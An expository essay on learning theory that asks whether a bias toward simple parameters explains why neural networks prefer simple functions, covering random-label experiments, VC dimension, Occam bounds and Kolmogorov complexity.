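# Model complexity and Kolmogorov complexity: why a bias toward simple parameters does not by itself explain simplicity bias in neural networks

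## Parameters, functions and the puzzle of generalisation

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its parameters, or weights. Training adjusts these weights, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a few labelled examples at a time and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on those examples. A trained network generalises if it also gives correct outputs for examples it wasn't trained on.

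One common explanation of why neural networks generalise relies on two different measures of simplicity. Model-relative complexity is the amount of information needed to specify a function within a particular network. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that computes the function, regardless of which network is used to learn it. The explanation starts from a preference for low model-relative complexity and concludes that networks learn functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, so it needs a reason to think that functions that are simple by the first measure also tend to be simple by the second.

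Large networks often have many more parameters than there are training examples, and such a network can usually express many functions that fit the training set perfectly. The puzzle is that most of these functions generalise poorly to new data, yet training typically finds one that generalises well (Skalse, 2023, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*).

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave the puzzle its standard form. They trained several ordinary image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same architectures again with the same optimiser settings. A picture of a frog was now as likely to be labelled "truck" as "frog", so nothing in the training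 set could help classify a new image, and the expected test accuracy was about 10 per cent.

These are the accuracies they obtained, in per cent, with data augmentation (extra training images made by cropping) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) both switched off:

| Network | Parameters | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
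| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The run with random labels was hard to identify from training accuracy alone. Random labels also lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels without retuning reached 95.20 per cent accuracy on the training set and 0.11 per cent on the test set, where guessing gives 0.1 per cent.

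Penalties and augmentation do not explain the difference either. Using both raised the small Inception network's accuracy on the true test set from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. Regularisation added about 18 points on ImageNet, but the unregularised network still classified 59.80 per cent of test images correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can fit arbitrary labels on any n distinct data points in d dimensions. The network first projects the points onto a line, whose direction (d weights) is chosen so that no two points land in the same place. Each of its n hidden neurons switches on at its own threshold (n weights), and the thresholds are placed so that exactly one new neuron switches on before each successive point. The first point then activates one neuron, the second activates two, and so on. The matrix of activations is therefore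 triangular with no zeros on its diagonal, so one can invert it and solve for the n output weights that produce the required values. The experiment used CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, for which the formula gives 102,352 weights. The smallest network in the table has almost twelve times as many. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, but the experiment showed that SGD reaches them in practice.

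This troubled theorists because the classical guarantees of learning theory depend on limited expressivity, meaning a limit on how many different functions or labellings a model can produce. If a model can produce few labellings and one of them fits a large sample, the fit is unlikely to be luck, and performance on new data should be close to performance on the sample. One standard measure of expressivity, Rademacher complexity, measures how well the best function in the class can match random plus-or-minus labels on the sample. For a model that fits random labels perfectly, it is close to 1, the largest possible value, and the resulting guarantee puts no useful limit on the error on new data.

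The random labels also undermine the idea that SGD reaches only a small, well-behaved subset of the labellings the architecture can express. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that if SGD were restricted in this way, it should have failed to fit the random labels, but it fitted them. They add that this does not contradict the classical theorems, because modern networks do not meet the conditions for the theorems' guarantees, and a model without a guarantee may still generalise.

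Part of the puzzle also applies to other models. Skalse contrasts a network of 500,000 parameters, which generalises well from 50,000 images of handwritten digits, with a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points, which one would expect to generalise very badly. A commenter on the post objected that polynomial regression also often improves as one adds terms beyond the number needed for a perfect fit. Zhang and colleagues fitted the digits exactly with a kernel method, which is a linear model with one coefficient per training image, and it got only 1.2 per cent of the test digits wrong. In his reply to Skalse, the mathematician Daniel Murfet separated the question of how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks, out of all such models, do so on the data people care about. The second question is much harder, and an answer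 to it has to use some fact about neural networks in particular.

### A network with seven input bits

The terms needed to state an answer are easiest to learn from a small example. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network that takes seven bits as input and returns one bit. Seven bits can take 2^7 = 128 values, so a function from inputs to outputs is a table with 128 rows and a 0 or a 1 in each. Listing the outputs in a fixed order turns the function into a string of 128 bits. There are 2^128 such strings, roughly 3.4 × 10^38. Some follow a simple rule, such as "always 0" or "1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1", but almost all look like a record of coin tosses.

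Their network has two hidden layers of 40 neurons each. Every hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (its bias), and applies the ReLU rule, which leaves a positive result unchanged and otherwise outputs zero. The network has 2,001 parameters, including one bias per neuron.

- The *parameter space*, Θ, contains every possible setting θ of the 2,001 numbers.
- The *function space*, F, contains every table that some setting produces. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that for this network it includes almost all of the 2^128.
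- The *parameter-function map*, M: Θ → F, takes each setting θ to the table f_θ that the network computes with it. The architecture fixes this map before any training begins.

SGD moves about in Θ, while generalisation depends only on F, because two settings with the same table make the same mistakes.

Now draw the 2,001 parameters at random, for instance each from a bell curve, and write down the resulting table. The probability that it is the table f is P(f), the *prior over functions*. In symbols,

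P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ,

where p(θ) is the density from which one draws the parameters and the bracket equals 1 when θ computes f and 0 otherwise. P(f) is thus the share of parameter space, weighted by p, that computes f. For a network this small one can estimate it for the more probable functions by drawing millions of settings and counting how often each table turns up.

Training data enter by Bayes' rule. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, use the same seven-bit setting and let the training set S contain the correct outputs for 64 of the 128 inputs. The tables that agree with S number 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19, one for each way of filling in the missing rows. Bayes' rule gives

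P(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S).

Here P(S | f) is 1 if f agrees with all 64 examples and 0 if it misses any, and P(S) is the total prior probability of the tables that agree. So the data rule out the tables that don't fit, but don't change the relative probabilities of the rest. If f and g both fit, and f was a thousand times as probable as g beforehand, it still is afterwards.

Under a flat prior, every table is equally probable. For any row outside the training set, each table that fits the 64 training examples can be paired with another that differs from it only in that row, so exactly half of these tables have a 0 there and half have a 1. The learner can therefore only guess at random, whatever the true function is and however regular the examples look. Mingard and colleagues ran such an unbiased learner, and it did no better than chance.

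Any success on the missing rows that goes beyond luck must therefore come from *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one function to another when both fit the training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues keep this apart from regularisation, which gives up some fit to the data in exchange for simplicity. An inductive bias gives up nothing and only breaks ties. In the Bayesian picture it has two sources, the density p(θ) and the parameter-function map. (SGD is not a Bayesian learner, and how closely trained networks follow P(f | S) is a matter for experiment.)

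The same logic applies to image classification. With ten classes and 10,000 test images, there are 10^10,000 ways to label the test set. Each is compatible with a perfect score on the training set, but only one is entirely correct.

### Why many settings compute the same function

P(f) can vary from function to function because the parameter-function map is many-to-one, and unevenly so. Some of the redundancy is easy to see.

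Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. With two layers of 40 neurons, reordering a typical parameter setting in this way alone gives 40! × 40!, or about 7 × 10^95, settings with the same function.

Rescaling works because ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias, then halving its outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged. The same is true for any positive factor, so each of the 80 hidden neurons contributes a continuous line of equivalent settings.

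A neuron can also be dead, meaning that it outputs zero on every input. For example, a neuron in the first hidden layer is dead if its seven incoming weights are all at most 1 and its bias is −8. Its weighted sum can never exceed −1, so it outputs zero on all 128 inputs, and its 40 outgoing weights can take any values without changing the network's output. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) lists further cases of this kind, called hidden symmetries because neither permutation nor rescaling accounts for them. In one such case, two neurons in adjacent layers are never active on the same input, so the weight between them can generally change a little without any effect.

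Permutation and rescaling symmetries exist everywhere in parameter space, but hidden symmetries exist only in parts of it. Grigsby and colleagues proved that when no layer is narrower than the input, a region of non-zero volume has no hidden symmetries, while other regions have many. In their experiments on randomly initialised networks, the probability of having no hidden symmetries fell towards zero as they added layers and rose towards one as they increased the width and the input dimension together. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), Petzka and colleagues proved in 2020 that permutation and rescaling are the only symmetries of networks with a single hidden layer, except in one degenerate case.

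The data can add redundancy too. If one pixel is black in every image, changing the weights attached to it has no effect on the network's output for those images. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes the general case, in which the first-layer weights change along any direction that the inputs never occupy. The seven-bit network has another source of redundancy. Its table records only whether the final output is a 0 or a 1, so small changes to almost any setting leave all 128 entries unchanged.

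Skalse argues that redundancy does not solve the puzzle by itself. A network with a million parameters may express far fewer functions than that number suggests, but networks can fit random labels, so they can still express functions that generalise badly. If redundancy helps, it does so by giving some functions a much larger share of parameter space than others.

### The explanation in three steps

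That is where the explanation under examination begins. Reduced to its claims, it runs as follows.

1. Learning favours simple parameters.
2. Simple parameters compute simple functions.
3. Simple functions generalise.

Hoogland's *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* gives a condensed version of the argument that equates fewer parameters with simpler functions, and simpler functions with better generalisation. "Fewer parameters" here means fewer parameters that affect what the network computes, since the network keeps all its weights throughout.

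The word "simple" may change meaning from one line to the next. When people say that learning favours simple parameters, they mean that a point in parameter space is simple if one can change many of its numbers without changing what the network computes. In singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models with this sort of redundancy, a quantity called the learning coefficient measures it. At least for a Bayesian learner, the preference arises because greater redundancy tends to mean greater volume in parameter space, and greater volume means more probability.

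When people say that simple functions generalise, they usually mean simplicity as a property of the function alone. The table of 128 zeros is simple because a very short program prints it, and a typical table of coin tosses is not, because no program does much better than listing it. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation, and they regard the preference for simple functions as a substantive assumption that needs its own defence. The seven-bit case supports their view, because every learner gets half of the unseen rows wrong on average over all 2^128 possible targets, whichever functions it favours. Skalse accepts that simple functions generalise, but as an assumption about the problems found in the world, which mathematics cannot establish.

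The disputed claim is the middle one, that simple parameters compute simple functions. It is the only one that links a property of parameter settings to a property of tables. The amount of freedom around a setting measures how much of parameter space computes the same table. Whether that table is all zeros or a jumble of coin tosses depends on the parameter-function map. The claim looks plausible in the seven-bit network because of how that network is wired. If all 40 neurons in the second hidden layer are dead, hundreds of weights become free at once and the table is constant, which is as simple as a table can be.

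## What a model can express and how much information a task contains

To test whether simple parameters compute simple functions, we have to measure the simplicity of both. Statistical learning theory has measures of the complexity of a model, meaning the whole set of functions it can produce and sometimes the probability of each. Algorithmic information theory, which studies the lengths of computer programs, has measures of the complexity of a single function, regardless of the model that learned it.

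### Shattering and the VC dimension

In a task with two labels, 0 and 1, a *hypothesis* h is a function that assigns a label to each possible input. A *hypothesis class* H is the set of functions from which the learner chooses. For a neural network, H is the function space F.

A set of m inputs has 2^m possible labellings. H *shatters* the set if it contains a function that produces each of these labellings. The *VC dimension* of H, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinity if H shatters sets of every size.

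Suppose each input is a number and each hypothesis outputs 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. This class shatters any single point, because the threshold can lie on either side of it. It cannot shatter two points, because no threshold gives 1 to the smaller number and 0 to the larger. Its VC dimension is therefore 1. The class of all 2^128 tables on seven input bits shatters the full set of 128 inputs, so its VC dimension is 128. For n input bits, the class of all tables has VC dimension 2^n.

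The VC dimension of a class can differ from its number of parameters. The two are equal for the threshold class, which has one adjustable number and a VC dimension of 1, but Sterkenburg (2023), *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: The core argument*, gives a standard example of a one-parameter class with infinite VC dimension. Each hypothesis in this class answers 1 wherever sin(αx) is positive and 0 elsewhere, with α as the only parameter. For example, to give the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 the labels 1, 0 and 1, set α = 101π. Then αx is 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, and the sine is positive, negative and positive. For any other labelling, start from α = π and add 10π if 0.1 should get a 0, 100π if 0.01 should, and 1,000π if 0.001 should. The same method works for any number of inputs, because a real number can have as many digits as needed.

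The VC dimension matters because it limits how misleading a training set can be. Suppose that the m training examples and all future examples are independent draws from one distribution, about which the learner knows nothing else. Write L(h) for the error rate of h on new examples and L̂(h) for its error rate on the training examples. Then there is a constant C such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

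|L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ ε, where ε = C √((VCdim(H) + ln 1/δ) / m).

Because the inequality covers all of H at once, it still applies when the learner picks a function after looking at the data. Let ĥ be the function with the lowest training error and h* the one with the lowest true error. Then

L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ L̂(h*) + ε ≤ L(h*) + 2ε.

This is the agnostic PAC bound. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the 1 − δ and "approximately" to the 2ε. "Agnostic" means that the bound doesn't assume that H contains a perfect function. The learner comes close to the best function in H, but that function may still be bad. The probability refers to the draw of the training set, before anyone has seen it. Sterkenburg warns that this is not the probability that the particular function the learner has picked is good.

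A finite VC dimension is also necessary for any learner to have a guarantee of this kind. When the VC dimension is finite, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to it, up to constant factors.

The formula depends on the functions in H only through the labellings they jointly cover. Sterkenburg regards this as a strength. Rewriting the same functions in another notation can change how long or how wiggly each one looks, but it does not change the set of labellings. So the VC dimension is a fairly objective measure of the simplicity of a class. Its drawback is that it does not assign a number to any individual function in the class.

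### The Occam bound

The VC bound gives every function in the class the same margin of error, while another bound in learning theory gives each function its own. Its proof takes only a few lines for functions with no training errors.

Suppose that the true error rate of h is above ε. The chance that h still gets m independent examples right is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm), as the lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) show. Now choose a probability P(h) for every function in the class before seeing any data. The class may be infinite, as long as one can list its members. The total risk of failure one is prepared to accept is δ, and each h receives a share P(h)δ of it, a step that *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) describes. Setting e^(−εm) equal to P(h)δ and solving for ε gives a separate threshold for each h. The shares add up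 to at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h that fits all m examples satisfies

error(h) ≤ (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / m.

If H is finite and P is uniform, then ln 1/P(h) is ln |H|. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) credits that version to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work.

With m = 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the second term in the numerator is 4.6. A function with prior probability 2^−20 contributes 20 × ln 2 = 13.9 to the first term, so its error is at most about 1.8 per cent. A function with prior probability 2^−128, which is what a flat prior gives every table on seven bits, contributes 88.7, and the bound rises to 9.3 per cent. The bound is loose here because it has to hold for every distribution of inputs. If the thousand inputs are drawn uniformly at random from the 128 rows, they will cover every row about 95 per cent of the time, and a table that fits them all then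 has no error. With only 64 examples, the flat prior gives a bound of 146 per cent, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100 per cent.

When h makes some training errors, a similar argument gives a weaker result:

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2m).

For the same two functions, the margins above the training error are now 9.6 and 21.6 percentage points. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* states this version of the theorem "for all priors P". P can therefore be the network's own prior over functions or any other distribution that sums to at most 1, provided it is fixed without looking at the data.

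Suppose someone tosses a coin 128 times and records the results in a table r. Before seeing any training data, they give r a prior probability of 2^−20 and the table of 128 zeros a prior probability of 2^−128. If r fits a thousand training examples, it gets the 1.8 per cent guarantee. If the table of zeros fits them, it gets the weaker 9.3 per cent guarantee. Swapping the two prior probabilities would swap the guarantees, because the proof uses no property of r except its probability.

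This doesn't make random tables good predictors. If the true labels follow a rule chosen independently of the coin tosses, r has a 1/2 chance of matching the label of each input. Its chance of fitting 64 distinct inputs is then 2^−64, so the guarantee for r will almost never apply. A prior is useful when it favours functions that turn out to fit, and which functions fit depends on how labels are actually assigned in the world.

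In 1978, Judea Pearl observed that his guarantees for classes made up of all the hypotheses below a certain complexity would have been identical for an arbitrary class with the same number of members. Sterkenburg quotes this remark and reports that Herrmann developed the point in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which picks from small classes of complex hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee.

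Aaronson (2011), however, argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that small classes do involve simplicity. If we number the members of a class H, ⌈log₂ |H|⌉ bits are enough to identify any one of them. Every member of a small class therefore has a short description, but that description is only useful to someone who already has the numbered list. For example, ten bits can identify one of 1,024 random tables in a catalogue, but recovering the table also requires the catalogue.

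The same holds for any prior. A distribution P corresponds to a code that gives h a codeword of about log₂ 1/P(h) bits, so probable functions have short codewords. In the example above, the codeword for r is 20 bits long and the codeword for the table of zeros is 128 bits long. The term ln 1/P(h) in the bound is this length multiplied by ln 2. The length is a model-relative complexity, since it is the number of bits needed to specify h to someone who knows the model and its prior.

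### Priors that favour simple functions

In practice, people choose priors that favour functions they regard as simple. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses the example of binary decision trees, which classify an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about it. A tree of depth d has 2^d leaves, so there are 2^(2^d) ways to label them. The prior gives each labelled tree the probability 2^−(d+1) × 2^−(2^d), where the first factor is the probability of the depth and the second is the probability of the labels given that depth. A tree of depth 3 has probability 2^−12. With the same m and δ as before, its true error is at most 8 percentage points above its training error. A tree of depth 7 has probability 2^−136, and its true error is at most 22 points above its training error.

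Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization*, examines a rule that combines priors with the VC dimension. Divide a large class into subclasses H₁, H₂ and so on, and give each a weight w(n), with the weights adding up to at most 1. For a function from subclass n, the numerator under the square root becomes

VCdim(Hₙ) + ln 1/w(n) + ln 1/δ.

Minimising the training error plus this margin is called *structural risk minimisation*. A learner that does this may choose a function that makes some training errors if the function comes from a smaller or more heavily weighted subclass.

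Any division into subclasses comes with its own guarantee, and the theory gives no basis for choosing one division over another, even for polynomials, where dividing by degree seems natural. A preference for the smaller subclass helps if the true function is in it. In a comparison by Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues that Sterkenburg discusses, structural risk minimisation had the better guarantee when the true function was in a subclass of low VC dimension, and plain minimisation of training error had the better guarantee when it was in one of high VC dimension.

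So none of these guarantees implies that a model's preferred functions are simple in any sense independent of the model. Testing whether they are requires a measure of simplicity defined without reference to the model.

### Program length

Kolmogorov complexity is such a measure. To define it exactly, fix a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can run any program whatsoever, including one that imitates another computer. Programs are strings of bits. For a string x,

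K(x) = the length of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x.

A function f on n input bits is a table of 2^n output bits. K(f) can be defined as the length of the shortest program that prints this table, or of the shortest program that takes an input and returns the corresponding output. Given n, the two lengths differ by at most a constant, because a fixed amount of extra code turns either program into the other. The extra code either looks up one row of the printed table or runs the single-input program on every input in turn.

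The phrase "once n is known" refers to *conditional* complexity. K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x as input. If x is a sequence of a million coin tosses and y is the same sequence with every 0 and 1 swapped, each has a complexity of about a million bits on its own, but K(y | x) is tiny because "flip every bit" is a short instruction. For the constant function 0 on n bits, K(f | n) stays below a fixed number for all n, even though the function's table doubles in length with each extra input bit.

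Most functions have no such short program, as a counting argument shows. There are 2^i programs of length i, so there are 2^ℓ − 1 programs shorter than ℓ bits. Each prints at most one table, so fewer than 2^ℓ tables have complexity below ℓ. There are 2^N tables of length N = 2^n, and fewer than 2^(N−k) of them have complexity below N − k, so the fraction that can be shortened by more than k bits is less than 2^−k. For example, fewer than one in a thousand tables on seven bits (N = 128) has a program shorter than 118 bits. A table's complexity also can't be much greater than its length, because a program can contain the whole table and print it.

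Conditional complexity also measures how much information a task contains. Let X be the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and Y their labels. Each label is one of ten classes and takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits to write down, so the whole list takes about 166,000 bits. If the labels are random, a counting argument shows that K(Y | X) is more than 20 bits below that figure with probability less than one in a million, so the images almost never help describe the labels. A network that fits random labels perfectly must therefore hold almost all of these 166,000 bits in its weights. The networks in the experiment of Zhang and colleagues fit random labels perfectly or almost perfectly.

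A trained classifier gives an upper limit on the information in the real labels. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use the classifier's predictions to write the labels in a compact code. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of one half, that label takes one bit, and if it is almost certain and right, the label takes almost no bits. They then add the compressed size of the classifier, since the receiver needs it to decode the labels. On CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, the total was well below the length of a plain list of the labels. The real labels therefore contain less information than random ones, though the method can't show how much less, because a shorter description may exist that nobody has found.

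Program length can also define the prior in the Occam bound. Goldblum and colleagues take P(h) proportional to 2^−K(h), using a variant of K in which no program is the beginning of another, so that the sum of these probabilities cannot exceed 1. A function with a 20-bit program then gets the 1.8 per cent guarantee from the earlier calculation. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* gives a similar bound for whatever program the learner has found, even if it isn't the shortest. For a 20-bit program that guarantee is about 2.5 per cent, which is 0.7 points looser because the length was not fixed in advance. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses the storage size of a trained model to bound its complexity. In all these cases the preference for short programs comes from the choice of P, and the theorem would also hold for the prior that favours r.

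### The choice of reference machine

The definition of K mentions a particular machine U, and someone else might have chosen another machine, V. The *invariance theorem* limits the difference this can make. For any two universal machines there is a constant c, which does not depend on x, such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

To prove it, we put an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V, in front of the shortest program for x on V. The result is a program for x on U that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument with U and V swapped proves the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

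This is a strong result for large objects. The table of a function on 20 input bits has 2^20 bits, or about a million. If the interpreters take 10,000 bits, changing machines changes K by at most one per cent of the table's length, so a table that is nearly incompressible on one machine is nearly incompressible on the other. The theorem is even stronger for a rule that covers every n, such as "1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1". On every machine, the rule's complexity given n stays below a limit that does not depend on n, while the complexity of a typical table grows like 2^n.

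For small objects, the constant in the invariance theorem can be much larger than the object itself. The truth table of a function with seven input bits is 128 bits long, and an interpreter of 10,000 bits is almost eighty times as long. The theorem then allows a change of programming language to reverse the order of complexity of any two tables.

It is easy to build a machine V on which this happens, using the random table r from before. If the program is the single bit 0, V prints r. If the program starts with a 1, V removes that bit and runs the rest on U. V is universal, since it can do whatever U does with a program one bit longer. But on V the complexity of r is one bit, and only a table printed by the empty program could be simpler. The choice of machine has the same effect here as giving r a high prior probability did earlier. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) concludes that,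 for one given sequence, the difference between the complexities on two machines "can be literally anything" if the machines can be chosen after the sequence.

The counting argument still holds, because on every machine fewer than 2^ℓ tables have programs shorter than ℓ bits. The machine only affects which tables they are. So it makes sense to require a machine that was not designed around the object in question. This rules out V, because its description contains r. The requirement excludes the blatant cases but leaves many ordinary programming languages to choose from, and the complexities they assign to a 128-bit table can differ by more than the whole range of values that K takes.

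### Uncomputability and the practical stand-ins

No program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose one did. A second program could then use it to calculate the complexity of each string in order, and print the first string whose complexity is above a billion bits. This second program would consist of the first program, a few lines for the search and the number one billion, so it might be 100,000 bits long. But no program that short can print a string whose complexity is above a billion bits, which is a contradiction. If the first program were enormous, the same argument would work with a number larger than a billion.

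The length of any program that prints x is an upper limit on K(x), and further searching can lower that limit. But to prove that no shorter program exists, we would have to know what every shorter program that is still running will eventually do, and there is no general way to find out whether a program will ever stop.

Researchers therefore approximate Kolmogorov complexity with other measures, most commonly Lempel-Ziv length, which belongs to the family of methods behind ZIP files. The procedure reads a string from left to right and cuts it into phrases, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. More phrases mean higher complexity. A string of 128 zeros yields two phrases, the first zero and everything after it. A record of coin tosses yields many more. Mingard and colleagues apply a measure of this kind to the 128-bit tables of their seven-bit functions.

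A string with a low Lempel-Ziv length must have a short program, because one can combine the compressed string with a program that unpacks it. But a string with a high Lempel-Ziv length may also have a short program. For example, a short program can produce the first million binary digits of π, but Lempel-Ziv barely compresses them because they contain hardly any repetition. The length also depends on the order of the rows in a function's table. The function that copies the first input bit has a table of 64 zeros followed by 64 ones when the inputs are in numerical order, but its table looks random when they are in a scrambled order.

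Mingard and colleagues report that other complexity measures gave similar results, and they don't consider their choice of Lempel-Ziv fundamental. Sterkenburg objects to moving from these results to claims about "the" Kolmogorov complexity. He finds it interesting that certain networks have a bias in line with a certain type of compression algorithm, but thinks the appeal to a universal measure adds nothing to that finding. He is right about the label for a 128-bit table, because the additive constant makes K almost meaningless at that size. But the finding doesn't depend on the label. Lempel-Ziv length is computed without using the network's weights or wiring, so its correlation with the network's prior still links a property of the model to a quantity defined independently of it.

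### Short programs without small circuits

Other stand-ins measure how large a circuit or formula a function f needs. A *Boolean circuit* consists of AND, OR and NOT gates wired together without loops, and the *circuit size* of f is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes it. *Formula length* is the length of the shortest logical expression for f. A circuit can send one gate's output to several others, whereas a formula has to repeat a subexpression everywhere it is used, so formulas are often longer.

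A small circuit always gives a short program. A list of each gate's type and the sources of its two inputs fully describes the circuit. With s gates and n inputs, this list takes roughly 2s log₂(s + n) bits, plus a little for the gate types. A short general-purpose program can then simulate the circuit from this list.

The reverse doesn't hold. A short program can require a large circuit, because program length doesn't measure running time. A ten-line loop can run a trillion times. A circuit has no loops, so it needs separate gates for each repetition unless there is a shortcut, and for some functions there isn't one.

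To construct one, we first count circuits the way we counted programs earlier. For functions of 20 input bits, describing a circuit with 30,000 gates takes about 940,000 bits, so there are at most about 2^940,000 such circuits. There are 2^1,048,576 functions, so almost none of them has a circuit of that size or smaller. Let g be the first function, in numerical order of truth tables, that no circuit of up to 30,000 gates computes.

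The last two sentences are in effect a program for g. It lists the tables, tries every circuit of up to 30,000 gates on each, and prints the first table that no such circuit computes. In code, this might take a few thousand bits, compared with about a million for a typical table of that size. The program would run for longer than any physical computer could, but K(g) depends only on program length, so it is small even though g has no small circuit.

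This distinction matters for neural networks because an ordinary feed-forward network resembles a circuit. It performs a fixed number of operations on every input and cannot repeat a step until some condition holds. A function with a short but slow program may therefore have no compact form in such a network. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse conjectures that fully connected networks favour functions with small circuits, or something very close to that, but says this still needs checking. If he is right, the claim that networks prefer simple functions is true when simplicity means circuit size, but only partly true when it means program length. The two measures agree on functions that are quick to compute, which may include most functions that people want networks to learn.

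### A simple model of a complex function, and the reverse

The clearest example of a simple model computing a complex function uses the random table r, now on n input bits, for which K(r) is about 2^n bits. A model that can compute only r has the hypothesis class {r}, even if it has a million weights, as long as the wiring ensures that none of them affects the output. Its VC dimension is 0, because the class contains only one of the two possible labels for any input. The prior over functions gives r a probability of 1, so ln 1/P(r) = 0 and specifying r within the model takes no information. Every weight is free to vary, so the learning coefficient, singular learning theory's measure of the complexity of a parameter setting, is also zero when r is the true function.

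The information in r is in the model's wiring, so a program that describes the model must contain the table. Measures of what the model can express leave this information out because they count only what remains to be specified once the model is given. Murfet makes a related point about the learning coefficient in his reply to Skalse, distinguishing how complex something is to represent with a model's parameters from an "intrinsic model-free complexity".

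If r fits a thousand examples, the Occam bound for this model gives an error of at most 0.46 per cent at δ = 0.01. A model that can compute only the constant function 0 gets the same bound when that function fits a thousand examples. Neither model learns in any useful sense, since each returns its one function whatever the data are.

A model that can compute every function on n bits has the highest possible VC dimension, 2^n. Its class includes the constant function, for which K(f | n) is a small fixed number, so a learner with this model can return a very simple function. Whether it tends to do so depends on how it chooses among the functions that fit the data, which the VC dimension does not measure.

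Mingard and colleagues ran an experiment that raised a learner's capacity while keeping its bias the same. They used seven-bit functions and 100 training examples, allowed the learner to return only functions whose Lempel-Ziv complexity was at most K_M, and then raised K_M. Learners typically could not fit the training data when K_M was below the target function's complexity, and they made the fewest errors when the two were equal. Above that point, the error rate of a learner that chose at random among the allowed functions grew linearly with K_M. The PAC bound also grows linearly, because it contains the logarithm of the number of allowed functions, which rises exponentially with K_M. The error rate of a network with a strong bias toward simple functions hardly changed. The network could return the same additional complex functions as the random learner, but it rarely did.

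The class in this experiment is small when K_M is low because few functions are that simple. This could explain why low capacity and simple functions so often occur together in practice. As Sterkenburg notes, complex objects usually outnumber simple ones, so a class that includes everything up to some level of complexity grows as that level rises. But the connection depends on filling the class with the simplest functions first. A class of 1,024 random tables is as small as a class of the 1,024 simplest ones, and the flat-prior bound is the same for both.

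The measures differ in what they describe and in which choices affect their value:

| Measure | What it is a property of | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | A class of functions | The labellings that the class can produce |
| Occam term, ln 1/P(h) | A function in a class with a prior | The prior, which one may choose freely before seeing the data |
| Kolmogorov complexity, K(f) | A single function | The reference machine, up to an additive constant |
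| Conditional complexity, K(Y given X) | A single object, relative to another one | The reference machine and the information supplied |
| Lempel-Ziv length | A single function, written as a table | The compression method and the order of the rows |
| Circuit size | A single function | The permitted types of gate |
| Formula length | A single function | The permitted logical symbols |

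## The complexity of a parameter setting inside a model

The claim that learning favours simple parameters is about a point θ in parameter space, and such a point can be simple in several ways.

### Few weights, small weights, flat surroundings

The crudest measure counts the nonzero weights, and a setting with few of them is called *sparse*. Another measure is the *squared norm*, the sum of the squares of all the weights. Weight decay penalises it directly. A Gaussian prior centred on zero also favours settings with a small squared norm, because the log density falls in proportion to it. A third measure is *flatness*, or how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from θ. People usually measure it by the curvature of the loss, given by its second derivatives.

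One can also measure complexity by counting the bits needed to store the weights. Flat regions need fewer bits, because the network works almost as well when every weight is rounded coarsely. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, trace the idea to LeCun and colleagues in 1989 and to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who used flat minima in 1997 to quantify the complexity of a trained network.

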